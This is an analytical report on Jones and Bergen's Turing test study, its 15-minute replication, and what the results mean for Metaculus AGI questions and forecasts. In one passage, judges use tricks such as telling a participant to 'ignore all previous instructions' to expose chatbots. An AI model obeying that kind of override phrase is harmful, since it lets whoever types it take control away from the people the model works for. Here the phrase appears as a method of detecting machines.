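| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
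| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, LLaMa did about as well as the people it competed against, and GPT-4.5 did much better. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona because it did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. This selection does not inflate GPT-4.5's 73%, because they measured it in new games and had registered their hypotheses in advance.

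GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is odd for a test of indistinguishability, because judges would have picked a perfect imitator half the time. They evidently noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also seem more human than others, and that a machine can win by matching a judge's expectations of a person better than most real people do. They also suggest that the human participants might have done as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

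In a test with informed judges, a judge who knew what GPT-4.5's persona was like could reverse the usual verdict and identify the machine by the same traits that usually made it pass as human. The judges in this study had little chance to learn those traits, since each was due to meet the GPT-4.5 persona only once.

### The 15-minute replication

Five minutes is a fifth of the time the later Loebner finals allowed each human-machine pair. Jones and Bergen ran a replication in which every game lasted exactly 15 minutes, to find out whether the short limit explained their results. In the replication, 205 Prolific participants played 396 games. OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen tested GPT-5 with the same persona instead.

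Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's result was only marginally above chance. But judges could not reliably identify either language model, even though they exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are different models, so GPT-5's lower score does not show that extra time helped judges. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison. Among Prolific judges, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Each figure is based on only 73 to 151 games, so either fall could be chance. Within the five-minute study, judges also did better against LLaMa in longer games, but in the replication the number of messages made no difference.

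The replication left out the students, who had been the better judges. In the five-minute games, they correctly told LLaMa's persona from the human slightly more than half the time, while Prolific judges usually mistook it for the human. We therefore don't know how the students would have done with 15 minutes.

Results from a 15-minute test are also weak evidence of how a machine would do in a two-hour test. Suppose one reply in a hundred reveals the machine, and a judge who sees no such reply guesses at random. At the pace of these games, a judge gets about four replies from the machine in five minutes, 11 in 15 minutes and 88 in two hours. The machine's win rate would be 48% at five minutes, 45% at 15 minutes and 21% at two hours. With 150 games, an experimenter could not reliably distinguish 45% from 50%, so a machine with this weakness could pass at 15 minutes and fail badly at two hours.

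### The study and the Metaculus clauses

| | Jones and Bergen's study | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 or 15 minutes for each pair | Long enough by the rules of 2008 and 2009, too short by those of 2010 to 2018 | Far too short |
| Media | Text | Enough for silver | No images or audio files |
| Judges | Students and paid online participants | Not enough on the administrators' "well informed" reading | No rule on expertise |
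| Questions | Mostly small talk and personal questions | No rule | Judges must ask difficult questions that favour the humans |
| Result | Up to 73% at 5 minutes and 59% at 15 | Above the usual mark of half | No pass mark |
| Repetition | 1,419 games in all | Better evidence of reliability than one final | One demonstration is enough, if the administrators approve its design |

The study clearly does not satisfy the strong question. Its conversations were much shorter than the question requires, and judges could not send a photograph or ask for a voice message.

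The case that a chatbot could pass the weak question's test is much stronger. If each of four judges independently had a 73% chance of picking GPT-4.5 as the human, it would fool at least two of them about 94% of the time and win silver under the usual rule. Even if silver required fooling three judges, it would win about 70% of the time. GPT-5, which had a 59% win rate in the longer games, would fool at least two judges about 81% of the time. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 36%, which would give it about a 45% chance of fooling at least two.

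GPT-4.5 would also do well on the requirement to pass "reliably". With a 94% chance of winning each contest, it would win three in a row about 82% of the time, compared with 32% for a perfect imitator.

But the same calculation gives ELIZA a 23% chance of silver. More sophisticated programs than ELIZA entered the Loebner finals for years without winning silver, which suggests that the Loebner judges were harder to fool than the study's. The 94% therefore applies to a contest with the study's judges and time limit, and GPT-4.5's chance in the 2018 final could have been much lower.

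### Mollick's claim and the objections

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, claimed on X on 14 February that GPT-4.5 had passed a Loebner-style test. He made the claim again in March 2026.

Mollick's claim is reasonable if silver means fooling half of a panel of ordinary people in a short text conversation. Anthony's clause does not explicitly require more than that. The claim is weaker if silver means the 25-minute finals, and it fails if the judges must be well informed.

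Soon after the first results appeared, other people denied that AI had passed. In April 2025 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to the post *Large language models pass the Turing test*, argued that we should not say AI has passed until it does so under stricter conditions, like those of a Metaculus test. On Manifold, a trader in the *AGI When?* market who had tried the experiment online wrote that "the participants are not exactly smart". The trader argued that a sensible judge should never pick the machine as the human more than half the time, since guessing would give a better result. Another trader called the study a useful data point from the easy end of the range, and said a high-quality test would use AI experts as judges, people with science PhDs as the human participants, and interviews lasting hours.

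The study contains good evidence for the complaint about how judges behaved. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, including knowledge of current events, in only 12%. Jones and Bergen found that the judges who did best typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for manipulating chatbots, such as telling the participant to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did either. These methods may have worked, or the people who used them may have been better judges anyway. Either way, a panel that knew them would probably have done better.

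The evidence on expertise is less clear. Judges who said they knew more about language models, or who used chatbots more often, were not consistently more accurate. That is evidence against the idea that familiarity with chatbots is enough to tell them from people. But few people in such a sample are likely to be AI experts, so the result is weak evidence of how the panel required by Barnett's stand-alone test question would perform. Jones and Bergen propose tests with expert judges, sessions of an hour or more, and rewards for correct verdicts.

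The difference between the two groups also suggests that the choice of judges matters. Students asked more logic and mathematics questions than Prolific judges and were more accurate with almost every strategy. They may also have benefited from talking to fellow students, since they could ask about campus slang or places to eat. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet bans judges who know the human participants, but this would not remove the advantage, because two strangers can attend the same university. GPT-4.5 still won 69% of its games against the students.

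In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport separates people who deny that language models have passed the Turing test from those who accept the pass but deny that it shows intelligence. Only the first dispute affects how Metaculus should resolve its questions. A committee that thought GPT-4.5 won with slang and typing errors could still have to count the win, because Anthony's clause requires a pass regardless of how the machine achieves it.

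The weak question was still open in late October 2026, 19 months after the first results, but the Atari criterion alone could explain that.

### Personas and chatbots that admit to being AI

Another complaint is that a chatbot can fail a Turing test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Public chatbots refuse dangerous requests and readily say that they are AI, because their developers train them to. If developers never release a model without these habits, when a chatbot first passes might depend more on company policy than on progress in AI.

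Jones and Bergen agree that a language model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting what it is. But their basic prompt told the models to pretend to be human, and GPT-4.5 still won only 36% of its games, while GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. Admitting to being an AI therefore probably doesn't explain the whole failure. The models also needed instructions on what kind of person to be. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen attributes this to a limited ability "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

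It is debatable whether a persona prompt should count as part of the system. Jones and Bergen argue that it should, because every AI system needs some instructions (ELIZA is nothing but instructions) and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. But part of the skill in this case belonged to the researchers, who compared several prompts and kept the best. Neither Metaculus clause has a rule about prompts. A persona seems acceptable for the weak question, which is about what a system can do, but a model that could work out its own persona would be more impressive.

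Refusals seem to have been less of a problem than the complaint suggests. Judges recruited through Prolific were more likely than student judges to ask participants to say something taboo, which might expose a cautious chatbot, but they were still easier to fool. But a determined judge could make much more extreme requests, and a polite human might refuse those too.

Knowing too much still gives an AI away. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who picked as human the participant who did not know something or made an error, reasoning that an AI would have known better. This is a problem for the strong question, which requires the system that takes the Turing test to also average 90% on exam questions from many fields. A system that good would have to hide most of what it knows to pass as human. Judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour the humans, and the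 best of these may be ones that people get wrong in a recognisable way.

The persona that won these games would also be a poor choice for the stand-alone test question. That question requires all the confederates to have expert knowledge of AI, so the machine would have to imitate a specialist for two hours. A teenager who uses slang would stand out as soon as a judge asked something technical.

### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

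Metaculus's community median is the date by which forecasters collectively give an event a 50% chance of happening. The table shows the medians for both AGI questions, with a dash where no figure is available.

| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 1 January 2032 |
| 22 February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 |
| About July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
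| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| 6 December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

Around the end of 2024, Metaculus forecasters expected a weakly general system in about two years. Metaculus's figures from about July 2025 and for 31 August 2025 both put the median forecast in spring 2027. Blockchain.News reports that in March 2026 Mollick noted that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT, even though he counted most of the criteria as met. By June 2026 the median was mid-2028, again about two years away. By late October it had moved nearly ten months earlier, to September 2027.

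The October forecast also put a 25% chance on a date before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. The question resolves to the date a system is announced, so some forecasters may have thought that an already announced system would later turn out to qualify. Others may not have updated old forecasts.

The strong question's median has moved more. On Metaculus, it went from January 2032 to April 2030 within a few months, then back to 2033 by October 2025. Longterm Wiki recorded it as September 2032 in March 2026. It slipped to 2033 again in June, then returned to April 2030 by 6 December, according to Metaculus. Forecasters had expected the same month in February 2025, but it was now less than three and a half years away.

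Each of these dates is a forecast for all of a question's criteria together, not for the Turing test alone. A system must meet every criterion, so the probability that it has done so by a given date cannot exceed the probability that it has passed the Turing test by then. The median date for the Turing test alone must therefore be the same as the joint median or earlier, but the joint median does not show how much earlier.

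Forecasters can enter the same forecast while disagreeing about the Turing test. For example, one might be certain that a machine will pass the silver test by September 2027 but give it a 50% chance of exploring *Montezuma's Revenge* by then. Another might be certain about the game and give the silver test 50%. If both take the remaining criteria for granted, they will both forecast 50%. A third, who gives each of the two a 71% chance and treats them as independent, will also arrive at about 50%. A change in the median is ambiguous too, because forecasters might have changed their minds about the test, the game or the committee.

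In about October 2025, the stand-alone test question had a median of 10 May 2029, some 19 months after the weak question's median at the time. If forecasters were consistent, they must have thought the weak question's silver test was easier than a two-hour test with expert judges. The strong question's median was about four years after the stand-alone question's, so they probably expected another requirement, such as assembling the model car, to take longer than convincing expert judges. But only 175 people had forecast the stand-alone test, while more than 1,400 had forecast the strong question by the end of 2024, so differences between the groups may explain part of either gap.
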